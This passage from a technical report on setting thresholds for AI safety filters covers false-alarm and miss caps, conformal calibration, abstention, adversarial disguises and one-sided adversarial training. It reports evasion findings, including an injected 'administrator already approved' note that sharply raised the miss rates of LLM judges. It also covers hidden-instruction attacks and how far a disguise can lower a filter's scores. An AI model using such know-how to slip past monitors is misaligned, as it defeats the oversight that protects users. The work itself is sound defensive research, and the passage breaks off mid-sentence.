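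$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the smallest possible samples are:

| Cap on the false-alarm rate | Held-out harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The minimum number of calibration examples is roughly 3 divided by the cap on the false-alarm rate. A filter calibrated on so few usually has a false-alarm rate well below the cap, so it misses more harmful inputs than the cap requires. With 59 examples and a 5 per cent cap, the true false-alarm rate averages 1.7 per cent, and on the two bell curves the filter would typically miss about 60 per cent of harmful inputs.

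A filter that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day could collect 5,990 quickly, but someone has to check that they are harmless. If one message in a thousand is harmful, 5,990 unchecked messages contain about six harmful ones. The threshold would be the highest score in the sample, which would probably belong to one of those six. A filter set that high would miss about six in seven harmful messages. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes the same problem in general terms, where wrong labels make the algorithm too cautious. An adjusted version can correct for them if the defender knows how common they are.

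A team that has no particular cap in mind can compare possible caps using the NP-ROC bands that Tong and colleagues propose. An ordinary ROC curve shows observed error rates, which are not caps. In an NP-ROC plot, the horizontal axis shows levels that the true rate of the capped error stays below with probability $1-\delta$. At each level, the band gives a range for the detection rate, or more generally for one minus the uncapped error rate. This range comes from held-out examples of the other class. The cap and the range hold together with probability at least $1-2\delta$. If one classifier's whole band lies above another's at the chosen cap, the team can prefer it with some confidence.

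### Which error to cap

The mathematics works equally well for either error, but the term "type I error" can leave unclear which one an author has capped. In a textbook test of whether a message is harmful, a type I error is a false alarm. Tong and colleagues instead use "type I" for whichever error has priority. In their cancer example, that error is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy, which is a miss. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, apply the label to people whom a model wrongly predicts will reoffend, which is a false alarm. A claim that "type I error is below 5 per cent" could therefore describe a filter that rarely bothers users or one that rarely lets harm through. Readers can check most quickly by finding out which class the calibration examples came from, since a sample of harmless inputs can only be used to cap false alarms.

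#### Capping false alarms

Harmless examples are plentiful, and tomorrow's harmless traffic usually resembles today's. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested a cap of this kind on email filters. They used conformal calibration, which compares each new input with a set of known harmless ones. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores of the harmless calibration emails and $s(x)$ is the score of a new email, its p-value is

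$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

This is the share of emails at least as suspicious as the new one, counting the new one itself. The filter flags the email if $p(x) \le \alpha$. The guarantee requires the new harmless emails and the calibration emails to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. *Conf-Guard* (2026) explains this condition and applies the technique to jailbreaks spread over several turns of a conversation.

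The conformal guarantee is weaker than the order-statistic algorithm's because it holds only on average over the calibration samples the defender might have drawn. With 2,000 calibration emails and a 1 per cent cap, conformal calibration allows 19 of them to exceed the threshold, while the order-statistic algorithm with $\delta$ at 5 per cent allows 12. If no two emails share a score, the conformal threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 1 per cent in nearly half of all samples, though usually by only a fraction of a percentage point.

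Bista and colleagues used about 40,000 public emails, with 2,000 legitimate ones set aside for calibration. They compared BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task, with two older general-purpose models that they simply asked for a probability. The ordinary thresholds came from a separate validation set. At a cap of 1 per cent, the results on test emails were:

| Model | False alarms, ordinary threshold | Detected, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal | Detected, conformal |
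|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three models stayed under the cap after conformal calibration, but GPT-4o then missed 44 per cent of the unwanted emails. Bista and colleagues consider that unusable and recommend rejecting a model when the cap forces too many misses.

The cause is that the scores are coarse. GPT-4o used only ten different values and Claude Sonnet 4 only eleven, whereas BERT produced 1,176. Because so many emails share a score, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate jumps from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent between one possible threshold and the next. Averaging three randomized runs of GPT-4o gave 105 different scores and raised detection to 73 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80 per cent, but 17 per cent of the decisions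 then depended on a random number.

Tied scores probably also explain why the ordinary threshold for Claude Sonnet 4 produced four times as many false alarms as the cap allowed. The validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance alone is unlikely to have turned a 1 per cent rate into 4 per cent. BERT's scores had few ties, and the two methods differed little for it. In traffic where 2 per cent of emails are unwanted, conformal calibration would still cut BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

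Whether a filter stays under the cap also depends on where the calibration emails came from. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, its false-alarm rate was 2.1 per cent, twice the cap. A defender who launches in a new country or changes the model behind the filter should therefore recalibrate on fresh examples.

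#### Capping misses

A cap on misses is closer to what a safety team wants, since the directional requirement starts with harmful inputs. The calculation is the same with the classes swapped, so 59 held-out harmful examples are enough for a 5 per cent cap. But they must be a random sample of the harmful inputs the filter will receive in future.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, cap the miss rate of filters that consist of a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Such a filter often answers only "block" or "allow", so the defender has no threshold to move and can only change the instructions. One of their methods writes 20 versions of the instructions and uses held-out attacks to calculate an upper limit on each version's miss rate. It splits the permitted chance of failure across the versions, because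 one of 20 might look safe by luck. Among the versions whose upper limit is low enough, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. No version qualified in four of twelve tests. A second method, CRISP, uses the results to rewrite the instructions further, and it found acceptable instructions in all twelve.

CRISP's results on BIPIA, a set of documents of which some contain hidden instructions to the model, show what a miss cap costs:

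| Cap on the miss rate | Misses, GPT-4o mini | False alarms, GPT-4o mini | Misses, GPT-5.4 mini | False alarms, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 42% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 14% | 18% | 11% |

Every miss rate stayed under its cap. But even the best false-alarm rate, 11 per cent, would mean 1,100 false alarms for a service that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day. The filters did better on an easier set of direct attacks, where GPT-5.4 mini met the 10 per cent cap on misses with a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent.

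Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate the guarantee. Such changes are normal. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) point out that jailbreaks and kinds of harm keep appearing that are missing from every labelled collection. Their detector instead learns what safe inputs look like inside the model and flags anything unusual. On Meta's LLaMA3-8B model, it ranked a random unsafe input above a random safe one 94 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for a detector trained on labelled unsafe examples. It needs no harmful examples for training, but a cap on misses would still require them.

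A guarantee for each type of harm takes more data than an overall one. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples are needed for an 80 per cent chance of proving that an error rate is below 10 per cent. If the true rate is 5 per cent, one category needs 179 examples, and guaranteeing 50 categories at once takes 450 each. If the true rate is 9 per cent, those 50 categories need 13,407 each. Rare harms will seldom supply that many. For the mass-killing forecasts in Tong and colleagues' paper, for example, only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded the start of a mass killing. Half of those go into training, and the remaining 30 are too few to guarantee a miss rate below about 7 per cent, even with $\delta$ raised to 10 per cent.

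Some guarantees sound like miss caps but are much weaker. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, limits the expected share of actions that are both harmful and carried out. In this report's notation, that share is $\pi m$, the share of harmful inputs times the miss rate. If one action in a thousand is harmful, an agent with no safeguard meets a 1 per cent limit.

For most filters, capping false alarms is the practical choice because the defender can get a representative sample of harmless traffic and keep it up to date. The defender then has to measure misses separately and reject any filter that misses too many attacks. A cap on misses is still useful for a known, stable family of attacks, but it doesn't guarantee the same miss rate on new ones.

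### Letting the filter abstain

If the scores of the two classes overlap too much, no threshold keeps both error rates under their caps. On the two bell curves in Tong and colleagues' simulation, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent misses about 24 per cent of harmful inputs, and calibration cannot change that. Meeting both caps with the same score requires leaving some inputs undecided.

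Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, worked out how to meet an accuracy target with as few undecided inputs as possible. The best rule uses two thresholds on the likelihood ratio, passing inputs below the lower one, flagging those above the upper one, and leaving the rest undecided. In a model where each class follows a bell curve, the share of undecided inputs shrinks towards zero even as the accuracy target gets stricter, provided the classes are more than half as far apart as they would need to be without abstention.

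Ndaoud and colleagues set the thresholds from observed error rates, so their procedure has the same problem as the obvious method. When Rava and Gang tested it on simulated bell curves, it broke at least one cap in 50 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on how far apart the classes were. Their own method checks every pair of thresholds against labelled examples of both classes. It keeps the pairs whose error counts give strong evidence that both true rates are below their caps, then combines them into a rule that decides at least as many inputs as any single pair. A single probability calculation covers the whole search, so both caps hold together with probability $1-\delta$ however many pairs the method tries.

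With both caps at 10 per cent and the classes as far apart as in Tong and colleagues' simulation, this method left 42 per cent of inputs undecided. Knowing the two curves perfectly would have cut that to 19 per cent, so more than half of the undecided inputs were due to having only 500 calibration examples per class. When the classes were 1.5 times as far apart, the share fell to 1.7 per cent. Real data can be much harder. On records of whether 6,172 defendants in Florida reoffended, the method left 36 per cent of cases undecided with both caps at 30 per cent, 64 per cent at 25 per cent, and 96 per cent at 20 per cent.

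The caps apply only to inputs the filter decides, so a filter could leave nine in ten harmful inputs undecided and still meet a 5 per cent miss cap on the rest. As with any cap on misses, the method also needs a representative sample of harmful inputs.

A simpler way to decide which inputs to send to a human reviewer is to assign a loss to each error and to each review. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 99 for a miss, and 0.5 for each input sent to a reviewer who is always right. Review then has a lower expected loss than passing the input if the chance that it is harmful is above about 0.5 per cent, and a lower expected loss than flagging it if that chance is below 50 per cent. If the loss for a review is above 0.99, review is never worthwhile. Harmful inputs that go through while waiting for review count as misses.

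## How should the threshold change when harmful inputs can be disguised?

Disguises lower the scores of harmful inputs. How the threshold should change in response depends on the defender's objective. A defender who caps false alarms should keep the threshold unchanged, and one who caps misses should lower it. A defender who assigns a weight to each type of error may even have to raise it.

### One attack under three objectives

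Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful messages one centred on 4, both with standard deviation 1. An attacker can reword any harmful message to lower its score by 1, which moves the harmful curve to 3. Nobody alters harmless messages. The numbers are invented, and real disguises lower some scores more than others, but this simplified example can be solved exactly.

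If false alarms are capped at 1 per cent, the threshold should be 2.33, the score that 1 per cent of harmless messages exceed. Disguising harmful messages does not change the scores of harmless ones, so the threshold should stay at 2.33. A lower threshold would break the cap, and a higher one would miss more harmful messages. Disguises raise the miss rate at this threshold from 4.7 to 25 per cent, and reducing it requires a better classifier or a looser cap.

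Before the attack, a threshold of 2.36 keeps misses at 5 per cent. At that threshold, 26 per cent of disguised harmful messages would get through, so the defender must lower it to 1.36 to keep misses at 5 per cent. This raises false alarms from 0.9 to 8.8 per cent of harmless messages.

Either cap sets the threshold from the scores of one class, so the threshold changes only if the attacker can alter those scores. These figures also hold for an attacker who disguises a message only when doing so gets it through, because a harmful message still passes whenever its original score is no more than 1 above the threshold.

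Prices are less predictable because they make the threshold depend on both classes. Let $m$ be the gap between the centres of the two curves, and let

$$L = \ln\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}\right)$$

be the logarithm of the odds that a message is harmless times the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. The cost-sensitive rule flags a message when the logarithm of its likelihood ratio exceeds $L$. At score $s$ that logarithm is $ms - m^2/2$, so the best threshold is

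$$t = \frac{m}{2} + \frac{L}{m}$$

The disguises shrink $m$ from 4 to 3. The first term falls by 0.5 and the second rises by $L/12$, so the threshold falls if $L$ is below 6 and rises if $L$ is above 6. If a day's traffic contains 10,000 harmless messages and 10 harmful ones, the odds that a message is harmless are 1,000 to 1. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, $L$ is $\ln 10$, or 2.3, and the threshold falls. If the two errors are equally bad, $L$ is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, and the threshold rises.

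| | A miss costs 100 false alarms | Both errors cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold without disguises | 2.58 | 3.73 |
| Best threshold with disguises | 2.27 | 3.80 |
| Misses without disguises | 7.7% | 39% |
| Misses with disguises, old threshold | 34% | 77% |
| Misses with disguises, new threshold | 23% | 79% |
| False alarms, old threshold | 0.50% | 0.010% |
| False alarms, new threshold | 1.2% | 0.007% |

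The threshold can rise when harmful messages are disguised, because lowering it slightly catches only the additional harmful messages that score just below it. Disguises make harmful scores more common below 3.5, the midpoint between the old centre and the new one, and rarer above it. Lowering the threshold therefore helps a defender more than before if it started below 3.5, and less if it started above. In the second case, the defender should raise the threshold and flag fewer messages.

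Moving the threshold undoes little of the damage from disguises in either case. In the first column, if each false alarm counts as 1, the weighted total of the day's errors is 127 without disguises and 386 with them. The new threshold lowers the total to 349, removing about a seventh of the increase. In the second column, the reduction is less than 1 per cent.

### An attacker who can alter both classes

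Suppose an outsider can also raise the score of any harmless message by 1. If the 1 per cent cap on false alarms has to hold under this attack, the defender must plan for harmless scores centred on 1. The threshold rises to 3.33, and 63 per cent of disguised harmful messages get through.

A one-sided attacker who could lower harmful scores by 2 would cause the same miss rate as an attacker with a budget of 1 in each direction. The threshold would stay at 2.33 and the harmful curve would move to 2, again 0.33 below the threshold.

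Setting the threshold at 3.33 to guard against tampering that never happens makes the filter miss 63 per cent of disguised attacks instead of 25 per cent. Only about 4 in 10,000 ordinary harmless messages set off a false alarm at that threshold, far fewer than the cap allows.

The miss rate rises much less if outsiders can alter only some of the traffic. If they can alter 2 per cent of harmless messages and the false-alarm cap applies to the total, a threshold of 2.39 is enough, and the miss rate is 27 per cent. The altered messages would still have a false-alarm rate of about 8 per cent. That may be acceptable to a team worried about its total workload, but not to a customer whose messages are targeted.

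If misses are capped at 5 per cent, the threshold stays at 1.36 whether or not anyone alters harmless messages, but the filter would flag 36 per cent of the altered ones. If the threshold is instead set by weighting the two kinds of error, under the full two-sided attack it rises to 3.15 when a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, and to 5.45 when both errors count equally. At 5.45, the filter misses more than 99 per cent of attacks and is hardly worth running.

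### The detection game behind the example

Tondi and colleagues proved that the two budgets add up in a much more general setting. They treat detection as a game about sequences of $n$ symbols, which here could be the words of a message. Either a harmless source $P_0$ or a harmful source $P_1$ produces the sequence. An attacker who knows which source produced it may then change it by an average of up to $\Delta_0$ per symbol if the source is harmless, or $\Delta_1$ if it is harmful. The defender sees only the final sequence and decides based only on how often each symbol appears.

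In the Neyman-Pearson version of the game, the probability of a false alarm must be at most $e^{-n\lambda}$, even under the worst permitted attack on harmless sequences. Here $n$ is the sequence length and $\lambda$ is a positive number the defender chooses, so the cap becomes stricter as sequences grow longer. Within that limit, the defender tries to minimize misses and the attacker tries to maximize them.

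The defender's test uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of frequencies $Q$ is from what a source $P$ would normally produce:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_a Q(a)\,\ln\frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}$$

In a long sequence, source $P$ produces the frequencies $Q$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-nD(Q\|P)}$. Let $\hat{P}_y$ be the frequencies in the observed sequence $y$. In essence, the best tests are:

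$$\text{One-sided attacker: flag } y \text{ if } D(\hat{P}_y\,\|\,P_0) \ge \lambda$$

$$\text{Two-sided attacker: flag } y \text{ if } \min_{x:\,d(x,y)\le n\Delta_0} D(\hat{P}_x\,\|\,P_0) \ge \lambda$$

The one-sided test is the same as the test without any attacker, just as the threshold stayed at 2.33 in the example. Harmless sequences produce any set of frequencies with a divergence below $\lambda$ more often than the cap allows, so the defender can't flag it. Sets with a divergence of $\lambda$ or more are rare enough to flag. The defender can flag all of them together because the number of possible sets grows only as a power of $n$, which is slow compared with the exponential cap. The test therefore flags everything the cap permits, and no other permitted test does better in the long run, whatever the attacker does.

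A two-sided attacker can also tamper with harmless sequences, so the second test checks every sequence $x$ that the attacker could have turned into $y$. It flags $y$ only if none of these sequences looks like it came from the harmless source.

In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, Barni and Tondi (2013) extended the one-sided game to a defender who knows the harmless source only from a sample. The best test then compares the frequencies in the new sequence and in the sample with the frequencies in the two combined. The cap on false alarms still determines the test completely, so the defender does not need to know the harmful source or predict the disguise. But the attacker does better than they would against a defender who knows the harmless source exactly.

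#### Why the budgets add

For long sequences, the miss rate shrinks roughly like $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, where a larger $\varepsilon$ is better for the defender. Against a one-sided attacker with budget $\Delta$, the best achievable value is

$$\varepsilon(\Delta) = \min_{Q:\,D(Q\|P_0)\le\lambda}\;\; \min_{Q' \text{ within } \Delta \text{ of } Q} D(Q'\,\|\,P_1)$$

The outer minimum is over the frequencies $Q$ that pass the test. The inner minimum is over the frequencies $Q'$ that an attacker could turn into $Q$ by changing each symbol by at most $\Delta$ on average. The attack succeeds when the harmful source happens to produce a sequence that the attacker can alter, within this limit, into one that passes.

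Tondi and colleagues show that if the distance $d$ is a metric, the value against a two-sided attacker is $\varepsilon(\Delta_0 + \Delta_1)$. A metric is a distance, such as the number of changed words, that is the same in both directions and is never made shorter by going through a third point. A harmful sequence passes the two-sided test if the attacker can bring it close enough to a sequence that looks harmless. The attacker covers up to $\Delta_1$ of the distance, and the test's allowance for tampering with harmless sequences covers another $\Delta_0$.

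Suppose a filter counts suspicious words, which make up 10 per cent of the words in harmless texts and 50 per cent in harmful ones. An attacker who can replace 40 per cent of the words in harmful texts can make the two kinds indistinguishable to the filter, however long the texts are. An attacker who can alter both kinds needs to replace only 20 per cent of the words in each, because both can then contain 30 per cent suspicious words.

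If the budgets add up to 30 per cent, the filter can still work, but it needs much more text. With $\lambda$ close to zero, which gives the defender the best possible value of $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.368 per word without an attacker to 0.020 with one, so a text would have to be about 18 times as long to reduce the miss rate by the same factor. The result is the same however the 30 per cent is divided between the two kinds of text.

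When the distance is not a metric, as with squared distance, the two-sided attacker can be stronger than the sum of its two budgets suggests. In the bell-curve example, a shift of 1 has a squared size of 1, but the matching one-sided shift of 2 has a squared size of 4. Tondi and colleagues prove that for squared distances, two budgets of 1 can never make more sources indistinguishable than a single budget of 4.

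#### Prices in the general game

Tondi and colleagues also solve a version in which the defender minimizes a weighted sum of the two errors. In that version, the best test compares how hard it is to explain the sequence as altered harmless material with how hard it is to explain it as altered harmful material, so the test depends on both budgets. The defender has to anticipate the attack even when it is one-sided, which is why the threshold moved in the bell-curve example when the errors were weighted.

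Disguises may also have a downside for the attacker. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019), the attacker chooses a source from a permitted set, incurs a penalty that depends on the choice, and gains when the defender misses the attack. An equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its plan alone, may require the two sides to randomize. But if the harmless source is sufficiently far from all the attacker's options, the defender's errors shrink as the amount of data grows, at the same rate as if the attacker always used the source with the lowest penalty. With that much data, the defender catches almost every attack anyway, so the attacker gains too little from a better disguise to justify a higher penalty.

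That result gives a defender a reason not to plan for the worst possible disguise. It applies less well to attackers who use software to reword prompts with almost no effort and to short messages that a filter often misclassifies.

#### How far the theorem is from text

The theorem of Tondi and colleagues assumes memoryless sources, which choose each symbol independently of the ones before it, whereas words in a sentence depend on earlier words. It also severely restricts the defender, who can use only symbol frequencies, known as first-order statistics. A test based on word frequencies could not distinguish "Delete the malware, not the backups" from "Delete the backups, not the malware", because both contain the same words. Tondi and colleagues expect the results to extend to higher-order statistics, such as the frequencies of word pairs, and leave sources with some memory to future work.

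The sequences must also be very long. Barni and Tondi's one-sided proof subtracts a correction from $\lambda$ equal to the number of different symbols times $\log_2(n+1)/n$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the correction is about 500 bits per token for a 1,000-token prompt and still about 1 bit per token for a million-token prompt. The guarantee is meaningful only if $\lambda$ exceeds the correction, so it cannot give an error rate for a prompt of ordinary length.

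The distance in the theorem compares sequences of equal length, but many attacks on language models add text. The budgets may also differ in kind, for example when an outsider can only plant documents, and summing the budgets would then make little sense.

One part of the result does not need these assumptions. Suppose ten word changes turn a harmless text into a harmful one, and attackers may change six words in harmful texts while outsiders may change four in harmless ones. Both texts can then become the same intermediate text, and any filter that reads only the text will be wrong about one of them. If only harmful texts could be changed, an attacker would need all ten changes to force an error this way. The argument holds only if the changes preserve each author's purpose, and that condition is hard to express as a number of words.

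### Calibrating with a margin

A defender who caps the miss rate usually sets the threshold from a sample of harmful examples. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses what happens to the guarantee when attackers later disguise their inputs. The paper considers an AI agent that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or transferring money. Before each action, a language model judge scores how risky the action looks, and a gate blocks it if the score is too high.

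Suppose a task has $H$ steps and a harmful action may get through in at most a fraction $r$ of tasks. Ray's method calibrates the gate to miss at most $r/H$ of harmful actions at each step, and adding up the steps gives the limit $r$ for the whole task. Like other conformal guarantees, this one requires future inputs to resemble the calibration sample, and an attacker who disguises actions breaks that requirement.

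Let $\bar\eta$ be the largest increase in the miss rate that the attacker can cause at any threshold. Ray proves that the limit on unsafe tasks then becomes

$$\min\{1,\; r + H\bar\eta\}$$

With a 5 per cent limit, 20 steps and an attack that adds 5 percentage points to the miss rate, the formula gives 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

Ray found much larger increases than that. In one experiment, the text given to the judge included a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, went from missing 11 per cent of harmful instructions to missing 71 per cent. These figures come from only 35 harmful instructions, but the increases are too large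 to be chance. In a separate test, Ray calibrated a small judge to miss at most 10 per cent of harmful actions. It missed 3.7 per cent of the originals and 89 per cent of the disguised versions.

#### Two kinds of margin

Ray's repair is to calibrate to a stricter target. If the defender has proved that $\bar\eta$ is below $r/H$, calibrating to a miss rate of $r/H - \bar\eta$ restores the original limit but raises the false-alarm rate. If $\bar\eta$ is larger than $r/H$, the method can only block everything.

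This margin is wasteful because it has to cover the threshold at which the attack does the most damage. In the bell-curve example, a shift of 1 does the most damage at a threshold of 3.5, where it adds 38 percentage points to the miss rate. Ray's repair therefore fails with a 5 per cent cap and a single step. But lowering the threshold from 2.36 to 1.36 meets the same cap with a false-alarm rate of 8.8 per cent, because the attack adds less than 5 percentage points to the miss rate there.

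The difference remains large even for weak attacks. If an attacker can lower scores by only 0.1, $\bar\eta$ is 4 per cent, and Ray's repair must aim for a miss rate of 1 per cent. That gives a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent from lowering the threshold by 0.1.

The less demanding method works for any classifier if the defender can prove that no permitted disguise lowers a score by more than some amount $b$. A disguised input can then score below a threshold $t$ only if its original score was at most $t + b$. The defender can calibrate on unaltered harmful examples as usual, then subtract $b$ from the threshold. If the largest possible drop varies between examples, the defender can calibrate on the lowest score each example could reach.

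Both methods need a proof that covers every permitted disguise, and experiments cannot provide one. Eight of the eleven judges in Ray's experiment failed against a single fixed note, and a search for more effective notes might have done more damage to all eleven. A defender who sets the margin from known attacks may still get a better threshold, but it will not come with a guarantee.

Some methods adapt a filter to a new distribution using examples from it. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) gives one that handles changes in both classes. It allows the capped error to exceed its limit by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of new examples from the class on which that error is measured. The method could help a filter catch up with a disguise that has become common, but attackers can switch to another after the defender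 recalibrates.

#### Many steps and repeated attempts

The number of steps or attempts affects the threshold as much as the disguise does. If a filter misses 5 per cent of disguised messages and its misses are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent requires a miss rate of about 0.25 per cent per attempt. In the bell-curve example, the threshold would have to fall to 1.19 without disguises, with a false-alarm rate of 12 per cent, and to 0.19 with them, with a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent.

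A miss rate that low also requires a lot of data. Ray's method needs at least 399 harmful examples to calibrate to 0.25 per cent, and with fewer it blocks everything. The study's main benchmark had 35 harmful examples, and only half were used for calibration, so all 23 judges blocked every action at a 5 per cent cap, even for a single step. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the limit by the number of steps, but it requires a sample of complete tasks that resemble future ones.

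### Who pays for a stricter threshold

Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, so it also flags more inputs from harmless users. Researchers in strategic classification study this problem for decisions such as loans and university admissions, where people change their applications to get a better result. These researchers assume that honest people adapt too, whereas the directional requirement assumes that harmless inputs stay as they are. They also use "positive" for the outcome people want, such as a loan, whereas a positive result from a safety classifier is a flag.

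Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the effect on honest people by the "social burden". This is the average cost that a deserving person would have to pay to be accepted. If $c(x, x')$ is the cost of changing an application from $x$ to $x'$, the burden is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \text{ accepted}} c(x, x') \;\Big|\; \text{deserving}\Big]$$

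If looking more deserving always takes more effort and looking less deserving takes none, the threshold that gives the institution the highest accuracy after people adapt is at least as strict as the best threshold without gaming. Any gain in accuracy from a stricter threshold also raises the burden on deserving people.

In the bell-curve example, suppose that harmless users can reword blocked messages to lower their scores by 1, just as attackers can. With false alarms capped at 1 per cent after rewording, the threshold can fall from 2.33 to 1.33, and the filter is as accurate as it was before anyone used disguises, with a miss rate of 4.7 per cent. But it blocks 924 of 10,000 harmless messages at the first attempt, and users have to reword 824 of those to get them through.

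The accuracy figures don't include this extra work. If the users give up instead of rewording, the 824 blocked messages become false alarms, and the filter exceeds its cap. Attackers probably reword more skilfully than ordinary users, who may not know why the filter blocked their messages, so the real outcome is likely to be worse than in the example.

#### Unequal burdens

A stricter threshold can affect some honest groups more than others. Milli and colleagues prove that if deserving members of one group tend to look less deserving than those of another, the gap in burden between the groups grows as the threshold becomes stricter. This holds for a broad class of assumptions about the effort needed to change a score, including that effort is proportional to the change. If both groups look the same but every change takes proportionally more effort for one, the gap never shrinks as the threshold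 becomes stricter, and it generally grows.

A safety filter may wrongly flag security professionals more often than other users, because their harmless questions can resemble an attacker's. Suppose their harmless messages score 0.5 higher on average than other people's. When the defender lowers the threshold from 2.36 to 1.36 to keep misses at 5 per cent, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.9 to 8.8 per cent for most users and from 3.2 to about 20 per cent for security professionals.

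Milli and colleagues illustrated their result with 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If raising a score by one point costs everyone the same, a stricter lending threshold widens the gap in burden between the groups. The difference in scores comes from real data, but Milli and colleagues assumed the cost per point rather than measuring what borrowers spent to raise their scores.

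Ray's trials with a working agent show that a strict gate can reduce task completion even where it prevents no attacks. In 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded without a gate. Adding a strict gate blocked 85 per cent of the agent's proposed actions and cut the share of tasks completed from 26 to 16 per cent. Across all 949 tasks, the same gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, with the entire reduction coming from the other kinds of task. A defender could use a strict threshold for those tasks and a looser one for office work, as long as attackers did not start to target office work.

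#### Choosing something less than the strictest threshold

Milli and colleagues recommend weighing the burden on honest people against the gain in accuracy, which usually leads to an intermediate threshold. They also suggest tightening it gradually, because people need time to learn how to game a new classifier. Gradual tightening may be too slow for a safety filter, because a successful disguise can spread within days and one missed request may do serious harm.

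A change that lowers an input's score may disguise the harm or reduce it. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) describes a distinction between "gaming", which leaves a person's true qualifications unchanged, and "improving", which changes them. A user who rewords a request for malware as a homework question is gaming the filter. A user who drops the request for working code and asks how companies detect such malware has made the request less harmful, and the filter should let it through. Counting both as evasion would overstate the miss rate and push a defender who caps misses towards too strict a threshold.

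## How should the classifier be trained, and what does one-sided training break?

Moving the threshold undid only about a seventh of the damage from disguises in the bell-curve example, the more favourable of the two cases. To do better, a defender has to change the classifier so that a disguise lowers its scores by less, usually through adversarial training. During this training, an attacker (a person or a program) keeps searching for altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the defender trains on them with their correct labels. When the threat is one-sided, the attacker alters only harmful examples. This makes the classifier's task easier, but it can also produce a filter that flags anything resembling an attack.

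### The one-sided objective

Let $s_\theta(x)$ be the score that a classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives to input $x$. Let $\ell_1(s)$ be the loss on a harmful example, which is large when the score is low, and $\ell_0(s)$ the loss on a harmless one, which is large when the score is high. Symmetric adversarial training looks for the parameters that achieve

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x \text{ harmful}} \max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell_1(s_\theta(x')) \;+ \sum_{x \text{ harmless}} \max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell_0(s_\theta(x'))$$

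One-sided training keeps the inner search for harmful examples and drops it for harmless ones:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x \text{ harmful}} \max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell_1(s_\theta(x')) \;+ \sum_{x \text{ harmless}} \ell_0(s_\theta(x))$$

In each round of training, the attacker looks for the alteration that raises the loss most while the parameters are fixed. The defender then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on whatever the attacker found, and the steps repeat. Li and Vorobeychik's objective for spam filters has the one-sided form.

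Dropping half of the search reduces computation, but the larger benefit is fewer conflicting requirements. If an attacker can alter both classes, a harmful request and a harmless question can become the same text, as in the earlier example of ten word changes. The symmetric objective then requires the classifier to both flag and pass that text, which is impossible. Under the one-sided objective, the classifier can flag it and still pass the unaltered harmless question. A network of a given size can also represent only a limited level of complexity in the boundary between classes, and one-sided training uses none of that capacity to protect altered harmless inputs.

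This freedom is also a risk, because the one-sided objective doesn't penalize the classifier for flagging altered harmless inputs. Some of these are inputs only a saboteur would send, but others are ordinary prompts that happen to be missing from the training data.

### Weighting attacks by their cost

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, brought this idea to neural networks and combined it with certificates. Earlier cost-sensitive methods for adversarial settings had covered only simple classifiers. The defender fills in a cost matrix $C$, in which the entry $C_{jj'}$ is the harm done when an attacker alters an input of class $j$ so that the model assigns it to class $j'$. For a filter, a matrix with 1 for harmful-to-harmless and 0 everywhere else describes a one-sided threat. The training objective then becomes

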